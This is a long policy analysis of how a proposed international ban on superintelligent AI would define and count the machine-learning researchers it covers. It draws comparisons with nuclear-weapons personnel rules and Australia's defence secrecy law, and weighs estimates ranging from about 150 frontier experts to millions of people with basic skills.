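# Which Machine-Learning Experts a Personnel Control Regime Would Cover

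## What personnel controls would do, and what nuclear weapons can teach

A personnel control regime is a set of rules that license, vet or restrict the movement of people because of what they know or can do. Governments have run such regimes for decades over the people who design nuclear weapons or handle the material inside them. Some researchers now want governments to halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence, and a halt could bring similar rules into machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The drafters would first have to define a "covered person", someone the rules apply to. Unlike warhead designers, who work for a state at guarded sites, people who can improve a language model may work for a company, a university or nobody.

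Personnel controls come in three kinds. Licensing bars people from an activity unless they have official permission. Under the American "deemed export" rule, for example, a company must obtain a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, because the law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's country. Vetting checks a person's background and contacts before, and sometimes during, access to something sensitive, as with a security clearance. Movement control limits where people may travel, whom they may work for or what help they may give abroad. In its mildest form, officials only keep track of these things.

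Each kind of personnel control requires the drafter to define something different. For a licence, the drafter defines an act, and anyone who wants to perform it applies for one. For vetting, the drafter defines a post or a store of information, and the employer knows who is asking for access. Movement control applies outside work and continues after a person resigns, so the drafter has to define the people it covers by what they know. Most of the difficulty in covering machine-learning experts comes from movement controls.

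Building a frontier model, a general-purpose AI system trained at or near the largest scale of its time, takes several kinds of specialist. Data staff collect, filter and generate the training material. Pre-training staff choose the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then run the stage in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets. Reinforcement-learning staff train the model further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Cluster engineers spread the computation over thousands of chips and keep them running, and evaluators measure what the finished model can do. The closest thing to a legal list of this work is a definition in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The definition covers architectures, optimisers,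 data curation and generation, parallelism and training algorithms, and excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. The list is open-ended but does not mention evaluation, although evaluators at a leading company learn a good deal about how its models were made.

### The fullest draft of a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the most detailed text of a development ban so far. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under its fifteen articles, which are accompanied by commentary, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations,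 a measure of the computation used) and monitors all but small clusters of AI chips. The authors concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

Limits on computation alone would wear away, which is why the draft reaches researchers at all. On the historical trend that the authors cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three such years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Article VIII therefore restricts four categories of research:

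- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation required;
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods optimised to evade the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components;
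- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would classify all of this Restricted Research as Controlled or Banned. States would monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it. They would prohibit Banned Research and could not assist it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general cognitive capabilities.

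Nobody has yet worked out which experts would be covered. Article VIII includes no schedule of banned topics, and the division could redraw the categories later, which would change who counts as working on restricted topics. The commentary also describes a broader ban than the article does. The article uses the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically", while the commentary describes a ban covering "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and the two versions would cover very different numbers of people. The earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was broader still. It had five categories, including all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and its Article VIII had no exemption for applications.

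Under Article IX, each state would have a domestic agency stay in touch with researchers in "areas adjacent to Restricted Research", punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. At the international level, the draft suggests interviews, monitoring of employment status and resident auditors in high-risk organisations. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state might oversee them. Interviews and employment monitoring would apply to researchers who have previously worked on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas. The earlier version would also have had officials track their whereabouts.

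The draft defines neither half of that class, and a few invented cases show why the definitions matter. A former doctoral student who published one paper on a faster optimiser in 2021 and now teaches mathematics in a school has worked on a restricted topic, and Article IX contains no cut-off date or minimum contribution. She may be exempt because she is no longer a "researcher", but the draft does not define that word either. An engineer who improved a production process at a chip foundry falls under the fabrication category. Yet in their commentary Scher and colleagues treat monitoring chip engineers as optional for states willing to bear the cost, and suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper. A roboticist whose own research is exempt could still face interviews if she works in an "adjacent area".

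Who is covered depends mostly on the word "adjacent", which the draft leaves each state to interpret. The Research Controls division may clarify what counts as Restricted Research and where Controlled ends and Banned begins, but it has no stated power to define "adjacent". Two governments could therefore keep lists of very different lengths and both comply, which is awkward in an agreement designed for parties that do not trust each other.

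Later and parallel proposals narrow the class only a little. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the term "high-risk organizations and researchers" for those relatively likely to carry out impactful restricted research, for instance because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have relevant expertise and resources. This is an improvement, because it probably excludes the schoolteacher, who has some expertise but no resources. But someone would have to judge who is "relatively likely", and compared with whom, and the only examples Scher gives are two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also expects high-risk people to declare themselves to the authorities, which requires a definition that people can apply to themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviews with personnel who work on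 AI development and rates them highly feasible within a year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the interviewees are employees of the party under inspection. Both proposals identify people only by their employment. None of the four proposals contains a test that would give an official a yes or no answer about a named person.

### How US nuclear law draws its line

American nuclear law mostly avoids the question of who is an expert by starting with information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced in 1954, created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy, under *Restricted Data*, defines the category as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (in practice plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy,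 except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it belongs to the category from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory with no government contract. Whether the First Amendment permits this remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court ruled.

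*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government, provided that the scheme conforms to the law. A drafter who borrowed from the Act would inherit its unsettled constitutional question in a field where private organizations do far more of the work. The drafter would also inherit the requirement, in the text published by govinfo, that officials continuously review Restricted Data to decide what they can safely release.

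People come into the nuclear system through access. Those who need the most sensitive information or material must hold a clearance, which at the Department of Energy is the "Q" access authorisation. For the most dangerous posts the department adds a second layer, the Human Reliability Program, whose rules form Part 712 of the federal energy regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) applies to anyone who holds or seeks a position of one of these types:

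- a position with access to Category I special nuclear material (the quantities that need the strictest protection), or with responsibility for transporting or protecting it;
- a position with nuclear explosive duties, or with responsibility for working with, protecting or transporting nuclear explosives, devices or selected components;
- a position with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect such cargo in transit;
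- any other position from which someone could significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, if a senior official approves the designation.

People in these posts undergo a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year, along with random drug and alcohol tests at least once every twelve months. Some also take a counterintelligence polygraph. Officials must resolve any doubt against the individual. Someone who loses certification can have a hearing, with a lawyer at her own expense, but she must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify her return. If either side appeals, an under secretary makes the final decision.

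A person's knowledge of weapons physics does not affect whether the programme covers them. A driver who moves warheads is in it, while a retired warhead designer is not, though secrecy law still binds him. Managers must also keep the list of covered positions short. Before nominating an extra position, they must analyse whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the designation unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. An AI regime could use that rule almost word for word, since a company that makes its model weights hard to copy needs to vet fewer of the people who work near them.

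The government has also begun to set expiry dates for the nuclear personnel rules. In a direct final rule of 29 May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) attached conditional sunset dates to many of its regulations. Most would lapse after one year unless the department extended them, but Part 712 and the rules on access to classified nuclear information received five years. The rule was to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant adverse comments forced its withdrawal. Drafters who worry that an AI regime could outlast the reasons for it might want to include sunset dates from the start.

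### Was the nuclear workforce small and easy to find?

Nuclear weapons programmes involved large numbers of people, although comparisons with AI often assume that the nuclear experts were few and that governments knew their names. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for. In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, CIA director Robert Gates gave Congress an estimate that close to a million people had been involved in the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Around 2,000 of them were thought to have detailed knowledge of weapon design, and several thousand more to know how to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. These intelligence estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that about one in five hundred people in the programme had detailed design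 knowledge.

The nuclear cadre was small only under a strict definition. Under a comparably strict definition, the AI cadre is not obviously much larger, since MIRI puts the number of people able to contribute to frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands. But nuclear states could find their experts easily. In each country the state was in effect the only employer, through its agencies and contractors, so it knew who the experts were. It also knew where they were, because they worked at secret sites such as Los Alamos or the closed cities that Soviet maps omitted. And nobody could do the work without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so guarding the material was also a way to guard the people. The Human Reliability Program still relies on this link. Secrecy about the basic science mattered less. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* recounts that scientists had discovered the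 physics behind the bomb openly over the preceding decades.

The Soviet case also shows how quickly such a list can go out of date. Once the state could no longer pay its weapons scientists, the payroll stopped being a reliable guide to where they were or what they might do next. In 1994 the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep them employed on peaceful projects, and Scher and colleagues cite the centre as their precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. An AI ban would deliberately cause a similar disruption by ending the work that holds frontier research teams together, and Scher and colleagues expect that some experts would lose their jobs. Employee lists would start to go out of date on the day the ban took effect, unless officials had copied them beforehand.

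Machine learning partly meets one of the three nuclear conditions. Training at the frontier needs thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce, expensive and traceable, and MIRI's draft relies on controlling them much as nuclear safeguards rely on controlling uranium. But the employers are mostly private and spread over many countries, and much of the knowledge is published. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that a small group pursuing a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. A government could not find those people by controlling specialised chips.

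### Three purposes and the lists they need

Drafters tend to write of "monitoring researchers" as one job. It is at least three, and the people who matter differ in each.

One purpose of personnel controls is to protect secrets. A regime with this purpose would cover people with access to something an adversary lacks, such as model weights or an unpublished training method. The list can come from access logs, and it will include system administrators and security staff who could not train a model themselves. It can also shrink over time. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and notes that even with perfect secrecy, outsiders would still have what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If protecting secrets is the regime's only purpose, it should stop covering a person once the secrets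 she knows have been published.

Another purpose is to detect banned work. The relevant people are those who might do the work or would notice it, and many who would notice it have no technical skill, such as the official who signed the budget, the broker who rented out the chips, a contractor or a spouse. The whistleblower protections in MIRI's Article X already extend to suppliers, public officials and family members, and they don't require a list. Where officials do need a list, for interviews, it can be incomplete, because a large project has many members who might expose it. Suppose that the list includes each member of a covert team with probability r, that each interview exposes the project with probability q, and that the chances are independent. The probability of detection is then 1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ for a team of n. If r is 50% and q is 5%, a team of fifty has a 72% chance of exposure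 and a team of five has a 12% chance. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence overstates the chance of detection if team members rehearse a shared story. But the example shows that an incomplete list works poorly against small groups, which are also the groups that worry MIRI.

A state may also want to prevent its experts from working for a government that has not joined the ban, or from advising it over a video call. MIRI's Article VIII anticipates remote cases, such as a company in one country hiring an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The relevant experts are those with rare practical skill, including some who left the field years ago and hold no secrets or access. Missing one of them is serious because a single emigrant may take the skill with him, but wrongly listing someone is also serious because that person may lose a job or the right to travel.

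These purposes can also work against each other. MIRI's Article X promises whistleblowers asylum, safe-conduct documents and secure transit out of their country. An exit ban meant to stop AI researchers from helping outsiders would trap the whistleblowers whose escape the detection system depends on. It would also discourage researchers from declaring themselves high-risk.

Recall and precision, two measures from statistics, help compare definitions. A definition's recall is the share it covers of the people the regime needs to reach. Its precision is the share of the people it covers whom the regime needs to reach. Suppose a country has 200 people whose emigration would materially help a foreign AI programme, and a rule covers 1,000 people, 150 of them from that group. The rule's recall is 75% (150 of 200) and its precision is 15% (150 of 1,000). Tightening the rule to cover 150 people,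 90 of them from that group, would raise precision to 60% and lower recall to 45%.

A rule's precision and recall depend on its purpose. Suppose the same country has 400 people who hold current training secrets, and 100 of them are among the original 1,000. As a way of keeping secrets in, the rule has a recall of 25% and a precision of 10%, even though the names on the list are the same. Precision is easier to check, because officials can sample their own list and ask how many of those people they needed to include. To estimate recall, they must find people who should be on the list but aren't, using a method that doesn't depend on the definition they are testing.

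## How many people could be covered

Published counts of machine-learning experts range from about 150 people to many millions. Most were compiled for hiring, comparing countries or planning education, and each defines "expert" to suit its purpose. A drafter who uses one of these counts also adopts its definition, and several of the definitions would suit a personnel control regime badly.

### People who could lead a frontier project

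The narrowest widely quoted figure comes from David Luan, who in 2025 ran Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast *Decoder*, Heath (2025) asked him how many people in the world actually know what they are doing. Luan was well placed to judge because he had led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then run Google's work on large language models and co-founded Adept, a start-up that built AI agents.

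He replied that the number depends on how generous one wants to be. There are "probably sub 150" people, he said, who can plan and carry out the training of a whole frontier model and whom he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had a critical mass of those 150. He put the total below a thousand.

Luan's estimate is a hiring judgement, based on whether he would trust someone with the money. He named nobody, so no one else can check his count. A government worried about a secret project needs to know who could succeed after a few wasted training runs, and that group is probably larger. Luan also had an interest in the subject. In the same interview he defended very high pay for researchers as rational because so few people have the experience, and he had come to Amazon himself through a deal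 that brought over Adept's leaders.

Other recruiters gave figures that overlap with Luan's. Reuters reported in May 2025 that eight sources put the elite group at between a few dozen and about a thousand people. This is only weak support for his estimate, because the range is wide and people in the same job market tend to repeat each other's estimates.

Luan says the number is small because a training project produces a single set of weights, so every decision interferes with every other and adding people soon makes a team worse. Few people therefore get a place on a well-funded project, and he expects this to remain true even as the field grows. This matters to a drafter because his 150 is partly a count of available places, and some people outside it might do as well if a company gave them the chips.

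He also thinks that newcomers can reach the frontier quickly. Some of the best people in the field, he said, had started only three or four years earlier, and recruits from physics or quantitative finance make a large difference very fast. Reuters found that companies were hiring on this basis. Anthropic, for example, had been recruiting theoretical physicists, according to Zeki Data, a firm that looks for undiscovered AI talent. A register of the 150 would therefore go out of date within a few years if frontier training continued anywhere. An effective worldwide ban would slow the turnover, since fewer newcomers would get experience of frontier training, but a handful of veterans could still train newcomers in a covert project.

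In the commentary to MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues give a slightly wider figure, writing that a group "likely numbering in the hundreds" is critical to frontier development. They call this a common belief, but the only support they cite is Luan's 150, so their figure and his should count as one piece of evidence. They don't mention his further 500, although a total of 650 fits "hundreds" better than 150 does.

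### Technical staff at the leading companies

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers on their technical staff. They started from the names that six developers each credited on one model.

| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
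| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| **Total** | | **2,708** |

They then raised the total to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little about their contributors, and for any other companies with enough talent. This allowance of 2,292 uncounted people makes up 46% of the total.

The figure of 2,708 could be too high or too low, because companies credit people by different rules. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists anyone who worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration. DeepSeek's paper includes data annotators and business and compliance staff, and puts an asterisk beside people who had already left. Google credited nearly seven times as many people as Moonshot AI. Some of that gap reflects team size, but some must reflect Google crediting people more generously. The total would be 6,810 if all six companies had listed as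 many people as Google, and 1,008 if they had all listed as few as Moonshot AI.

Double counting also inflates the total. The six lists date from early 2024 to August 2025, and anyone who worked on Gemini 1.5 and then moved to OpenAI in time for GPT-5 appears twice. But each list also leaves out researchers whose ideas haven't yet reached a product, everyone hired since, and colleagues who worked on a different model, such as an image or speech system.

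Experts have continued to move between companies in 2026. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Meta spent heavily to bring leading researchers into its superintelligence group, and several of them soon left, some for OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. GeekWire reported in 2026 that Luan was leaving Amazon, less than two years after he arrived, to start something new.

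Someone who moves from Meta to OpenAI is still one of the 5,000, but someone who leaves for a new company may drop out of the count while knowing as much as before. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced her own start-up in February 2025, and Reuters reported that its team numbered about 60 by May. None of the six contributor lists covers that start-up, so it would enter the estimate only through the allowance for missing firms.

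Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that in October 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and ran AI at Tesla, guessed that about 5,000 people have internal access to the most advanced AI systems. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* adds that his figures are deliberately rough and do not come from a survey. His number matches the earlier estimate by Scher and colleagues, but this is probably a coincidence, because he was counting people who can use unreleased systems. That group includes some people who could not train a model and leaves out people who trained earlier models and then left the companies.

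The top companies probably had a few thousand people building models in 2025. The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 5,000, and a regime that bases its budget or staffing plan on that number should allow for a total at least twice as high.

### Conference authors and attendees

Outside the companies, Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but they do not explain how they derived the figure. Attendance is also an odd proxy for expertise, because recruiters, sponsors and journalists attend conferences and many paper authors do not. Someone who goes to three conferences in a year may be counted three times.

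Authors are a better unit, and there are good recent figures for NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, reports that the 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The 2022 conference had 9,617 unique authors, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The total grew about 2.7-fold in three years, or nearly 39% a year.

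The NeurIPS author count gives a rough check on the 70,000 figure. People in the field usually rank two other general conferences, ICML and ICLR, alongside NeurIPS. Suppose each had as many authors as NeurIPS did in 2025. The three together would then have 25,677 authors if the same people published at all of them, and 77,031 if nobody published at more than one. The overlap is considerable because the same research groups submit to all three. So 70,000 is probably too high for a single year's authors, though it could easily be too low for everyone who has published at these conferences over the past decade.

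The two groups contain very different kinds of experts. The Carnegie study calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI research, but even if all of Luan's 150 had published at the 2025 conference, they would make up only 0.6% of its authors. Many NeurIPS authors are students, and many others work on theory or scientific applications that have little to do with training large models. The author list also leaves out staff at companies that no longer publish much of their frontier work.

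NeurIPS authors may be the group that best fits the wording of MIRI's draft. The Carnegie study describes their research as including work on advancing model capabilities and improving computational efficiency and scalability. Article VIII would restrict much the same subjects when the gains are large, so some of these researchers could face interviews under Article IX. Nobody has measured what share would qualify. If one in ten did, a single year's conference would add about 2,600 people, and if half did, about 12,800. Earlier conferences would add more, because the draft has no cut-off date. Scher and colleagues argue that top researchers are few enough for states to track a significant fraction of them. That is plausible for the leading companies' staff, but the group Article IX covers is probably several times larger.

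Even the conference data are incomplete for individual authors. The Carnegie researchers tracked the careers of 10,280 of the 25,677 authors, or 40%, using structured online profiles in which authors list their education and employment. An official who tried to turn the author count into a register would have the same problem, and the people without public profiles might include some of those he most wanted to find.

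### Hardware workers and people with basic skills

Two of the four categories of Restricted Research in MIRI's draft concern chips, so Scher and colleagues also count hardware workers. They add the employees of ten companies:

- Samsung, 263,000 (2024)
- Huawei, 208,000 (2024)
- Intel, 125,000 (2023)
- TSMC, 84,000 (2025)
- SK Hynix, 47,000 (2024)
- ASML, 44,000 (2024)
- Micron, 43,000 (2023)
- Nvidia, 36,000 (2025)
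- AMD, 26,000 (2023)
- SMIC, 20,000 (2023)

Scher and colleagues round the sum, 896,000, to about a million. It includes everyone on the companies' payrolls, including cleaners, lawyers and sales staff. Samsung and Huawei account for more than half, yet both make phones and many other products unrelated to AI chips. The figures also come from different years. Intel announced in July 2025 that it would cut its core workforce to about 75,000 by the end of that year, and using that number would lower the sum to 846,000. Scher and colleagues list the size of Google's chip division as unknown and leave out Broadcom, which helps design AI chips, and equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

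They acknowledge that the core technical staff are probably a small subset of the million, and that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. They don't show how they reached that last figure. If it is right, adding these chip experts to a register of frontier AI developers would roughly double the register, rather than add a million people to it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the widest group, people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI, numbers in the "single digit or tens of millions". They base this mainly on the 8 million users that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, had in April 2025, and the roughly 4.8 million people who had taken the online machine-learning course by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. As broader reference points, they cite 47 million professional software developers in 2025 and about 100 million developers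 on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023.

None of these figures is a count of people able to improve a model. A Hugging Face user may have opened an account to download one file, and one person can hold several accounts. Most people who enrol in free online courses do not finish them. If only one in ten of Ng's students had completed the course, the figure would fall from 4.8 million to 480,000. The two groups also overlap to an unknown degree, so adding them would be a mistake. Many capable people are in neither group, since a physics doctorate or a few years of numerical programming can prepare someone as well as Ng's course.

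In a more recent estimate, Karpathy guesses that around 20 million people use the best publicly available language models professionally, mainly in programming and mathematics. Using a model is a different skill from building one, but the gap may be narrowing. Axios reports that some researchers think their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, because they expect AI systems to automate more of the work of improving AI. If they are right, a register of today's experts will cover a shrinking share of the people who could do dangerous work, and the regime would have to depend more on controlling chips.

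### Two American ways of counting

Governments and academics have counted AI workers for reasons unrelated to a ban. Their definitions are more explicit than those behind the estimates above, but they also vary more.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics category "computer and information research scientists" had about 40,000 jobs in 2024. It covers people who do research into fundamental computer and information science as theorists, designers or inventors. This is the closest official American statistic to a count of AI researchers, but it is a poor match. It includes researchers in databases, cryptography and programming languages. It probably excludes many of the engineers who train models, because employers and statisticians can classify them as software developers or data scientists. It also excludes university professors who combine research with teaching, because the government classifies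 them as postsecondary teachers.

The other definition counts people by what they could do. In a 2021 study, Diana Gehlhaus and Santiago Mutis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, counted the American AI workforce. They included people who were qualified to work on an AI development team and people with enough knowledge and skill to join one with minimal training. The 54 occupations they chose covered technical jobs as well as the product and commercial roles needed to bring an AI system to market. The total was about 14 million workers in 2018, or roughly 9% of employed Americans.

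CSET's figure is about 350 times the Bureau's, although both describe the same country and come from careful work with official data. The six years between them explain very little of the gap. The Bureau classifies people by the job they hold, while CSET classifies them by the jobs they could move into. CSET's breadth suits its purpose, since a government that wants more AI workers should know who could retrain. A drafter of movement controls also cares about potential, but potential measured by occupation includes almost everyone who works with computers, and the sales and legal staff around them.

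Neither count could serve as a list of the people covered. The Bureau collects its data under a confidentiality law that forbids non-statistical use, so it could not give a licensing office the names. CSET worked from occupational totals, which don't include names.

### From the narrowest count to the widest

| Group | Size | What the author counted | Multiple of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to lead frontier training | under 150 | one recruiter's judgement | 1 |
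| The same, with his further valuable contributors | about 650 | one recruiter's judgement | 4 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | names credited on six models, plus an allowance | 33 |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 25,677 | authors of accepted papers | 170 |
| US computer and information research scientists | about 40,000 | jobs in one occupation | 270 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | attendance, method not given | 470 |
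| Employees of ten hardware companies | 896,000 | whole payrolls | 6,000 |
| Hugging Face users | 8 million | accounts | 53,000 |
| CSET's US AI workforce | 14 million | workers in 54 occupations | 93,000 |

Among the counts of people with AI skill that Scher and colleagues use, the largest is about 53,000 times the smallest. CSET's count is about 93,000 times the smallest, even though it covers only the United States. The smaller groups are not always subsets of the larger ones. Most of the hardware employees have never trained a model, and Luan's 150 may include founders and independent researchers who are on no company's list.

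In the Soviet nuclear programme, the corresponding ratio of the whole workforce to the weapon designers was about 500. That workforce did not include everyone who had studied physics, so the fairer comparison is with the technical staff of the leading AI companies, where the ratio is only about 33. Frontier AI companies look much like a weapons programme, with a small core of experts inside a workforce that the employer can name. The difference is that millions of people outside the companies know some of the techniques, and no employer or ministry has a list of them.

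The choice of group also determines how many officials the regime would need. If officials interviewed every covered person once a year, and each interview took two officials a full day, including preparation and a written report, 5,000 covered people would require about 45 interviewers working 220 days a year. Covering 70,000 people would require about 640 interviewers, and covering 8 million would require about 73,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a total staff of roughly 2,500. Interviews would therefore be practical for the staff of the leading companies, expensive but possible for published researchers, and impractical for everyone with basic skills. The workload per interview is invented, but halving or doubling it would not change this conclusion.

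## Covering people who have trained frontier models

The most direct way to find people who could break a ban on frontier training is to look for those who have done such training. A rule based on that experience would cover most of Luan's 150 and much of the technical staff at the leading companies, but would leave out nearly all of the millions who have taken an online course or opened a Hugging Face account. Whether someone worked on a particular model is also a matter of fact, even if officials struggle to establish it, whereas what counts as "adjacent" in MIRI's Article IX is a matter of opinion.

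The rule would cover anyone who has done certain kinds of work on certain training runs within a certain number of years, and whose experience some authority has confirmed. The drafter has to specify the kinds of work, the training runs, the number of years and the authority.

### Which training runs count

Using the ban's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to decide whose past work counts would spare the drafter a second definition, but it would cover the staff of many companies that never led the field. Scher and colleagues, who would also require approval and monitoring for runs down to 10²² FLOP, set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. That caution makes sense for future runs. However, they note that many models near the frontier are only slightly above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone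 can download, at roughly 5 × 10²⁴.

The rule would also miss engineers who left the industry after working on GPT-3. OpenAI trained that model in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the limit, although it was far larger than earlier language models.

A drafter could instead set a relative threshold, for example a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run of the same year. GPT-3 would then count. But if the largest run of 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that year's threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall short of it by a factor of about twelve. DeepSeek's engineers are known for getting strong results from modest computation, which is the skill a secret project would most want. Covering any run that meets either test would close both gaps but make the list longer.

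The drafter must also decide which computation counts as part of a training run. DeepSeek made R1 by training an earlier model further. If the rule counts all the computation behind a model, a hobbyist who downloads R1 and adjusts it has contributed to a run above the limit. If it counts only the new computation, it may not cover DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning staff, because most of the total probably went into the earlier model. A sensible compromise is to count all the computation that one organisation has used on a model and its predecessors. Abandoned runs should count too, since engineers learn a lot from runs that fail.

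Few people know how much computation their project used, so those who must declare themselves need a simpler test. The regime could publish a list of named training runs, such as GPT-5 and Llama 3, and each person would only have to check whether they worked on one. A general clause would still have to cover runs that no company has announced.

### Which work on a run counts

A control regime would have some reason to cover each kind of specialist on a training project, but also a reason to hesitate.

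| Work | Reason to cover it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Network design and training settings | A bad choice can waste the whole run | Published papers describe much of it |
| Training code | Its writers know how to spread one model over thousands of chips | Good open-source versions exist |
| Data selection and generation | Companies guard these methods closely | The category shades into routine labelling |
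| Cluster operation | Failures are frequent and practice is scarce | Engineers at other supercomputers have similar skills |
| Management | Managers know who is good and can rebuild a team | Some understand little of the method |

Managers are the easiest group to misclassify. A director who approved a budget has learned little that would help a foreign laboratory, while a research lead who no longer writes code may be the most useful recruit on the project. Coverage should therefore depend on the technical decisions a person made, not on rank.

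The definition should also require a minimum amount of work. Meta credited people who worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration, and the regime could use the same threshold. For a fifteen-month project, that would mean three months' work. This would exclude lawyers who reviewed one contract and engineers who fixed one bug. Unfortunately, it would also exclude a specialist who came in for two weeks to fix a training run that kept failing.

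The test could instead be whether someone had authority to change the run's settings or stop it. Few people hold that authority, and the company's access system usually records who they are. But this test would miss a researcher whose small experiments settled the design months before the run began. A regime could use both tests, so that people who met either one would register and give interviews, but only those with authority over a run would need permission to work for a foreign developer. The strictest requirement would then apply to a group closer in size to Luan's 150 than to the 5,000.

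### How long experience should count

Australia already has a law under which a person's duties depend on their past work and how long ago they did it. The *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024* makes it a crime for former defence staff to work for a foreign military or government body without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Act covers every country except those the defence minister has excluded, such as the United States. "Government body" includes companies that are controlled by a foreign state and receive special rights or benefits from it.

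The Australian rules cover, by default, everyone who has left the permanent forces, the Department of Defence or the Australian Submarine Agency. The minister then exempts people according to the kind of work they did and how long ago they did it. A separate instrument lists the jobs, each with a waiting period. The department says this period should last until a person's knowledge has lost enough value to make them a low security risk. People who held several jobs must check each one, and the department advises anyone who cannot find their old job on the list to apply for an authorisation.

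Doubt therefore counts against the individual. According to a decision chart from the Australian Department of Defence (2025), people who are unsure whether their periods have run out need an authorisation. In court, a defendant who relies on an exception must be able to point to some evidence for it. However, the Act gives applicants several procedural protections. The minister must consider the applicant's former role, length of service, access to information and proposed work. A refusal must come with reasons, and the applicant can ask for a review. An authorisation lasts no more than three years.

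In August 2024, three months after the Act took effect, the Australian Government corrected its list of restricted jobs. The *Defence (Non-foreign work restricted individual) Amendment Determination 2024* cut the waiting period for a military band role from ten years to one; the government described the original figure as a technical error. The amendment also set a five-year period for all legal officers, who had previously faced one year or ten depending on which table listed their job. It clarified that completing the waiting period for one job does not end the waiting periods for any others the person has held.

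The same amendment gave air traffic controllers a shorter period of one year. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* proposed raising this to five years because of the sensitivity of the information controllers manage. The consultation paper would also lengthen three other periods and correct seven job-title entries, some of which listed the wrong former title. These errors are small, but they matter to the people who held those jobs because the law carries a 20-year penalty.

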